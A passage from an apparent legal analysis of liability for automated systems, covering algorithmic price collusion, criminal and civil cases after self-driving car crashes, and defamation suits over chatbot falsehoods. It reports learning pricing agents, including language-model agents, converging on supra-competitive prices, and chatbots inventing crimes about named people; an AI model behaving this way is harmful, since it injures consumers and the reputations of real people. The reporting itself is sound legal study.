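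The court held that a national court could presume that an agency took part if it knew of the message. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, reported the cap to the authorities, or regularly given discounts above the cap. Sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency knew of it, but a court could infer knowledge from the message and other evidence if the agency had a fair chance to respond. An agency that had overlooked the message was therefore innocent, even though the software capped its discounts too.

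### RealPage and Cendyn

Whether American landlords agreed on rents has been a harder question, because nobody sent them a message announcing a common price. RealPage sells software that recommends rents for flats, and it based its recommendations on confidential lease data from competing landlords. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants sue on the theory that the landlords had agreed with each other through RealPage. The tenants alleged that each landlord handed over its data knowing that its competitors did the same and that the software would use all of it. The reasoning resembles *Eturas*, since the landlords' alleged knowledge of the shared system helped to connect them to an agreement.

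The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added some large landlords as defendants. By October 2025, more than two dozen defendants in the tenants' case had agreed to pay a total of over $141 million. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, proposed that November, barred the company from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old, and required it to accept a monitor. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing.

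*Gibson v. Cendyn* had the opposite result. Guests at Las Vegas hotels sued over pricing software that the hotels had licensed from the same company, Cendyn. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other and challenged only the licences between each hotel and Cendyn. The court held that buying the same software as a competitor does not in itself restrain competition.

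The two cases are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because RealPage's software allegedly passed confidential information between competitors and Cendyn's did not. But this distinction helps firms that can arrive at similar prices using public data. It also leaves open how a court would treat many competitors who knowingly bought a program because it kept all their prices high.

### High prices without an agreement

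Pricing programs may be able to keep prices high without a common supplier or confidential data. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $1,500 a day until the other responds, and then both earn $600. A program that tries different prices and records the results may learn that a cut earns less in the long run. If both stations use such programs, prices can stay high without anyone discussing them.

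In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices, but they usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many for a real shop to run. However, Fish and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on a language model quickly reached high prices too, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

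There is some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied pricing software at German petrol stations and found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. That fits the simulations, but the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked.

When a pricing program learns to keep prices high, even complete knowledge of what it is doing may not make anyone liable. An engineer who notices that her trading program is spoofing and leaves it running is in serious legal trouble, but a shop manager can knowingly leave such a pricing program running without having agreed to anything. American courts have allowed human sellers to keep prices high without an agreement, partly because courts could hardly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices. The Federal Trade Commission can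 challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but it lost such a case in 1984, when a federal appeals court demanded evidence of either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The agency would have little evidence of either if the program had been trained only to make a profit.

Some American states have changed their laws to cover pricing software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to recommend prices. It applies to landlords who act knowingly or recklessly, and treats use of the software as an unlawful agreement. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing program as part of a conspiracy, prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the program's prices, and makes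 it easier for claimants to survive a motion to dismiss. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on rent-setting software in May 2025.

These laws respond to RealPage much more than to the simulations. California defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use, and New York's rule covers software that combines landlords' data. If two petrol stations each train their own program on prices that anyone can read from the road, it is not clear that either law applies.

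## Choosing between driver, operator and maker after a self-driving car breaks the law

After a crash in a partly automated car, the police usually have a suspect in the driver's seat, whereas a court may find that nobody agreed to anything when pricing programs keep prices high. Whether prosecutors look beyond the driver depends largely on how much of the driving the car was supposed to do alone.

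Engineers rank driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, which is *driver assistance*. It steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but a human has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A Waymo taxi is driverless, so within the area it serves, its software does all the driving and nobody on board has to pay attention.

A car with driver assistance still has a human driver who can be held responsible. After one fatal Autopilot crash, the road safety regulator NHTSA said that "every vehicle requires the human driver to be in control at all times" (Krisher and Dazio, 2022, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*). A driverless car has no human driver, so the police must either pursue a company or find that they have nobody to pursue under the traffic laws. A test car with a human backup falls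 between the two. Its makers hope to remove the backup one day, but until then prosecutors can treat her as the driver.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

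| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
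| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path; detects an emergency but holds back from braking | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

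Uber had deliberately programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake violently for no reason. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just make it less severe. Otherwise, Uber relied on the human operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

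For about a third of the time the car was moving, Vasquez had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes.

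#### The decision on Uber

The NTSB's findings contain much of the evidence a prosecutor would have wanted against Uber. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and there is no sign that anyone at Uber had checked Vasquez's before the crash. In the year before Herzberg died, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. It trained operators to expect jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them. Someone at Uber therefore knew that the software needed a human backup and that operators sometimes failed in that role.

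Uber could have answered that it banned phones, trained its operators for three weeks and sacked offenders, so it was entitled to expect Vasquez to watch the road. A jury never had to choose between these accounts. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Her decision removed the conflict, so she sent the case back and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

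Polk decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said that her letter was "not necessarily exculpatory" and might reveal little about future cases, according to Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*. Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) took it as a signal that technology companies could take egregious risks without punishment. Neither reading can be checked because the letter gave no reasons. Polk could have written it because she thought Uber had behaved well or merely because she doubted that she could prove otherwise.

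Although Uber was not charged, Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company settled with Herzberg's family at about the same time on undisclosed terms. Ryan Calo, who had earlier written about the shopping bot in St. Gallen, points out that a criminal case would have set Uber against the public, and that the court might have examined what it means to build faulty technology (Marshall, in *Why Wasn’t Uber Charged in a Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*).

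#### One job

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge could have meant eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023).

The plea reduced her punishment, even though it meant admitting a more blameworthy state of mind. Negligent homicide requires a gross failure to notice a risk, whereas endangerment means *recklessly* exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. But endangerment doesn't depend on anybody having died.

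Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. That version would have put some of the blame on Uber. But she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet recorded no such activity. At the sentencing, her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

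Critics of the outcome often borrow the title phrase of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). EPIC, a professional community of ethnographers, summarises the idea as a human protecting the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Herzberg's case fits this idea well because Uber designed a car that left the hardest moments to a human, and only that human was convicted.

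The NTSB's review of the research strengthens the criticism. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as the system improves because they go longer without seeing a failure. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. This is a good answer to the claim that Vasquez should not have been charged. Boredom explains why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a poor excuse for starting a television show, and her own lawyers accepted that one was playing. Brady's reply does not justify not charging Uber, though. The company chose how closely to supervise someone doing a job that people are known to do badly, and Vasquez's neglect does not excuse Uber's.

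### People v. Riad: a driver with no safety job

Kevin Aziz Riad was an ordinary Tesla owner, not a paid test driver. On 29 December 2019 his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer later testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

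In October 2021, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light on Autopilot with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was apparently the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system, yet Krisher and Dazio found that the charging documents didn't mention Autopilot. If the driver is always responsible, prosecutors didn't need to mention it, because running a red light on Autopilot is legally much like running one while asleep. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to argue about what the software did, but the charges also left out Tesla's part in the crash.

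Riad pleaded no contest to both gross-negligence counts, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him probation, with conditions that included 90 days of house arrest. The probation term was two years, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. Alcazar Lopez's widow told the Associated Press that she wanted harsher consequences for both Riad and Tesla (Carrier Management, 2023).

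In December 2023 the court ordered Riad to pay more than $23,000 in restitution. On the same day, Tesla recalled over 2 million vehicles to update the system that is supposed to keep drivers attentive. A lawyer for one victim's family said the crash would probably not have happened if Tesla had limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways (Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023)). The recall suggests that convicting one driver was a weak remedy for a problem in 2 million cars, though it doesn't prove that the old system caused the deaths in Gardena. The families had also sued Tesla, where they could argue about the car's design as well as Riad's driving.

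### Benavides v. Tesla: sharing the blame

A Miami jury heard that argument in a case about a different crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. Angulo and Benavides' family settled with McGee and continued their case against Tesla.

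They claimed that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three things they said the car lacked:

- *geofencing*, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was watching the road;
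- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted that he wasn't looking.

#### The missing crash data

Shortly after the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have this data. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered information from the car's computer showing the transfer, and the data was found. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected what was in front of it and failed to warn McGee. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

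Tesla's explanation may be true, since a large company can lose track of a file. But the plaintiffs could disprove what Tesla had told them only because they still had the car's computer and could pay someone to examine it. A driver facing a criminal charge often has neither the computer nor the money to have it examined, and he may need the same kind of data to show that the car did something he couldn't have expected.

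#### How 33% became $243 million

In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). They put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million (Hoodline, *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up*, 2026) and added punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for both plaintiffs | $129.0m |
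| McGee's 67%, which Tesla doesn't owe | $86.4m |
| Tesla's 33% | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | $200.0m |
| **Tesla's total** | **$242.6m** |

Under Florida law, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so the plaintiffs can't collect McGee's share from Tesla. The punitive damages aren't reduced in proportion to fault, so Tesla owes more than the victims' entire loss even though it was one-third responsible.

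Tesla says that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026)). The parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Tesla uses its own share of $42.6 million, which gives a cap of about $128 million and would reduce its total to roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and would leave the award unchanged. Either total is far more than the $60 million for which Tesla could have settled before the trial.

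#### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

The Chamber argues that the three missing features were not customary in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for phantom ones and cause other collisions. The concern about phantom hazards has some merit. The argument about custom is weaker for geofencing and driver cameras, because General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017. A system like that would not have worked on McGee's road, and he would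 have known that he had to drive himself. It is harder to say whether he would then have left his phone on the floor, since people also reach for phones in cars with no automation.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They say excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in Florida's Senate in March 2026.

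Riad's and McGee's crashes were similar, but Tesla faced different consequences, mostly because one case was criminal and the other civil. Riad was the only defendant in the Los Angeles County criminal case, which was about whether he was guilty. The civil jury in Miami could divide responsibility by percentage, so it could assign most of the blame to the driver and still hold Tesla partly responsible.

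### Tickets for a car with no driver

Minor offences show the problem of having no driver more clearly than fatal crashes do, because they are common and police normally deal with them on the spot. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it and found nobody inside. California's rules allowed police to ticket only a driver for a moving offence, so the officers phoned Waymo and let the car go.

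Parking violations by driverless cars were never hard to punish, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. The owner of the car that made the U-turn was also known, so the obstacle to punishing the U-turn was the wording of the traffic laws.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants permits to driverless fleets. Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, which introduced the notice, also requires companies to give emergency services a telephone line to someone who can help, and to move their cars out of an area when officials tell them to.

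The notice isn't a ticket and carries no fine of its own. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company of Waymo's size, though some critics consider the lack of one too lenient. A human driver who keeps running red lights eventually loses his licence, and the closest equivalent for a fleet is losing its permit, as Cruise did in California after its car dragged a pedestrian. The notices give the DMV a record it can use to decide whether to take a permit away. They are also more informative than a human's tickets, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one illegal U-turn may mean that thousands of cars would make it. The system is only a few months old, and it will achieve little if the DMV doesn't act on the notices.

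#### Texas and Arizona

Other states avoided California's problem by deciding in advance who counts as the driver. Since 2017 Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if nobody is in the car. Arizona lets police cite the company that tests or operates a driverless vehicle. Police in either state can therefore issue an ordinary traffic ticket to a company.

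A rule about who is legally responsible is of little use if patrol officers can't easily apply it at the roadside. In June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo that had driven into an oncoming lane. According to the dispatch record, he was "unable to issue citation to computer". The department later said that it could have cited the company but that doing so was not feasible.

In Texas, identifying self-driving cars that break the law has been easier than preventing further violations. In the first months of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The buses' cameras recorded the violations, so police did not have to pull a car over. The violations continued after Waymo changed its software, and in December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles while the federal regulator,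 NHTSA, investigated. The district reported further violations even after the recall. The tickets served mainly as evidence for NHTSA, which could demand a fix for the whole fleet.

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially, and lets the state suspend or revoke it if the cars endanger the public. This gives the Texas regulator more power and brings the state closer to California's approach, although police officers in Texas can still issue tickets as well.

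### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The British Parliament tried to settle who is responsible before driverless cars became common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

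Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, that person can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The immunity ends if the person fails to respond after the car signals them to take over and gives them enough time to do so. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

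If the car runs a red light, the regulator can order the company to make changes, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold what it has to disclose, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Cruise prosecution was also about what the company had told a regulator. An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the car's insurer pay injured people first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so they don't have to wait for the regulator or the courts to act against the company.

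The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, Riad or McGee. Uber's test car needed constant supervision, as does Autopilot, so neither could have passed the test for authorisation. A British prosecutor would have treated all three as drivers. The Act does address one reason drivers of such cars stop paying attention, by making it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to make people think it can drive itself. Tesla's critics have long complained that the name "Autopilot" gives that impression.

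Under the Act, a company that wants to tell customers to stop watching the road must accept responsibility for the driving. If it sells driver assistance instead, its customers will continue to face the criminal charges, so the moral crumple zone remains for them. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and British courts will have no cases in which to apply the immunity until then.

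## Suing over false statements by chatbots

When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, courts still apply defamation law written for people, although legislatures have begun to rewrite traffic law for driverless cars. The defendant is normally the company that runs the chatbot. In American cases, the hardest question is often what anyone at the company knew about a statement that no employee wrote or read.

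### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between American states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage his reputation. Opinions and obvious jokes don't count.
2. The defendant published it, which means only that it reached at least one other person.
3. The defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which has nothing to do with spite. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
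4. The statement caused harm, such as lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Some states presume harm from the gravest accusations.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI tried to defeat a claim at the first step by suggesting that ChatGPT's output can never really be fact because it is probabilistic. This argument is weak because defamation law is concerned with how a reader would take the words, and a user sees a confident sentence, not the probabilities behind it.

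Defamation requires publication, which means that someone other than the person defamed has read the statement. This is easy to prove against a newspaper, which prints the same words for everybody, but a chatbot answers one person at a time and may tell the next person something different. People often find out what a chatbot says about them by typing in their own names, which doesn't show that anyone else has read it.

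Fault is even harder to prove, because typically nobody at an AI company has any belief about a particular sentence its chatbot produces. A newspaper story has a reporter and usually an editor, whose notes and emails can show what they believed. As in the Law Commission's example of the AI system that misleads investors, staff know that the chatbot sometimes produces falsehoods, but that doesn't mean they knew about the one in dispute.

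### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The chatbot first replied that it couldn't open the link to the complaint, according to the ABA Journal. After more questions, it produced a summary saying the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, though the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

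Riehl was the only person who read the accusation. He sat on the board of the foundation, where Walters was a spokesman, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no detailed explanation. In May 2025, after the two sides had gathered their evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) says she gave three independent reasons. One concerned fault, including both negligence and actual malice.

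#### How a reader would take it

Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had given him its usual warnings that it could make mistakes. AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told him it could not access the internet and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes the order as treating the reasonable-reader ground as enough by itself to rule for OpenAI.

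The judge also held that a statement isn't defamatory if the person who reads it doesn't believe it. This holding is harder to defend, because it makes the same sentence defamatory or not depending on who reads it. A reader's disbelief seems better suited to showing that the statement did no harm. This ground also depends almost entirely on Riehl, and it would probably fail against a claimant whose customers had never heard that chatbots invent things.

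#### Negligence and actual malice

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, according to Benesch, and Walters called no witness to contradict him. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a program that it knew would make mistakes. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect the developer of a language model.

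She was right about that argument, but a better-prepared claimant could make others. He could have his own expert identify an affordable precaution that the company had skipped, such as making the chatbot refuse to summarise a document it can't open. He would also want to challenge the standard itself. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it.

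OpenAI began the statement of facts in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) by arguing that Walters was a nationally known public figure. A public figure has to prove actual malice, while a private person suing over actual losses does not. The judge agreed that Walters was a public figure, given the size of his radio audience, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the chatbot's answer to Riehl would probably be false.

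#### Damages

Walters admitted at his deposition that he had suffered no actual damage, and Goldman thinks he should have dropped the case then. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Almost any claimant who had lost a contract over a false statement and had asked for a retraction in writing would have a stronger claim for damages.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* concludes that the decision reassures developers but rests on narrow grounds. If the plaintiff had been a private business whose customers believed the chatbot, OpenAI would have lost most of its defences and had to rely mainly on having been careful.

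### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim in an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The company's executives found the overview in September 2024 when they searched for Wolf River on Google. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the overview included the claim that Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022, but never Wolf River. None of the four sources Google cited supported the claim, and Google's search box suggested adding "lawsuit" to the company's name.

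Wolf River sued in March 2025. Its complaint describes customers who believed the summary and acted on it:

| Date in March 2025 | Customer | Value of the cancelled business |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buyer of a solar system | $39,680 |
| 5 | Buyer of a larger system | $150,000 |
| 11 | A non-profit organisation | $174,044 |

The buyer who cancelled on 5 March did so even after Wolf River's chief executive assured him that the claims were false. Competitors also mentioned the supposed lawsuit to potential customers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private claimant with real losses.

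Wolf River will find it harder to prove the amount of its losses than their cause. It says that it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and puts its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The terminated contracts it cites come to about $388,000, and those with known dates are from 2025. They are good evidence that the AI Overview drove customers away, but a jury would need much more evidence to conclude that it caused losses more than 60 times larger. The profit Wolf River would have made on those contracts is also less than their price.

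The latest known ruling decided which court would hear the case and did not address defamation. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, which began when Wolf River's lawyers sent the letter claiming $24.7 million. The change of court may matter because large companies usually prefer federal judges, who have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

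### Robby Starbuck's two lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, before any judge ruled on his claim, and Meta took him on as an adviser on bias in its AI.

Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 statements about him by Google's AI products, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true. It asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

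On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Like the judge in *Mobley*, she had to assume that the allegations were true, and Delaware courts let a case proceed if the claimant could possibly win. Starbuck said that two people had approached him after reading such claims, and that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the output of a program that he accused of constantly generating falsehoods. Judge Adams replied that this particular statement might be true.

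The judge treated a second supposed admission the same way. When asked about its design, Google's AI had described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the program could examine its own programming.

Both admissions are poor evidence because a chatbot's account of itself is unreliable and a leading question can easily produce a confession. Starbuck can now ask for Google's logs, which should show how many people received the statements.

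His evidence that Google had notice is more promising. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google and several senior employees. A Google employee tried to help him, told him she had failed, and resigned. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came later, between 14 August and 17 October.

If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the right people read them, Starbuck, unlike Walters, has evidence that those people knew the statements were false. Neither is certain, as the court has not seen the letters, and he must eventually prove actual malice by the individuals responsible for the publication, not by Google in general. Judge Adams thought those individuals might include the legal department. She did not explain how lawyers would be responsible for the publication if they passed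 a complaint to engineers who then failed to fix the problem.

Google also relied on *Walters*, but Judge Adams rejected the argument, noting that Judge Cason had decided that case on evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and that Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. Walters, like Starbuck, survived a motion to dismiss, but he later lost. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that finding the two people who approached Starbuck would probably be a problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) stresses that the judge put off the novel questions, and Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

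No American jury is known to have returned a verdict in a case of this kind. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, doubts that many such cases will reach a jury, because she expects companies to settle when they look vulnerable.

### Courts that ask less about fault

In England a claimant doesn't normally have to prove that the publisher was careless, and the publisher has to prove that the statement was true. The claimant's main obstacle is the Defamation Act 2013, which requires serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks a claimant like Walters would struggle to show such harm, since the only person who read the accusation against him didn't believe it. She adds that English courts haven't yet decided who, if anyone, publishes a chatbot's words.

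Canadian common law treats fault similarly. The musician Ashley MacIsaac filed a claim in Ontario in February 2026 over an AI Overview that allegedly confused him with a convicted sex offender of the same surname. He says he learned of the error when a First Nation cancelled his concert, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026). No court has tested his allegations yet.

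#### German orders to stop

German courts have gone furthest, starting with a program much simpler than a chatbot. Google's autocomplete suggests the rest of a search as the user types. When people typed the name of a businessman who sold food supplements and cosmetics, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that users would think there was a real connection between the man and the suggested words, and that the suggestions were Google's own content because its software had produced them. But Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, and it became liable only if it failed to act after the person concerned had notified it.

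In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to repeat a claim made by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had written on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group that says it lives on donations. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. Other posts by Grok are part of the criminal investigation in Paris.

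A Munich court reached a similar result against Google in 2026. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* describes what happened when people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The overview had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The publishers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop, but ASIS International (2026) reports that Google left the false information in place.

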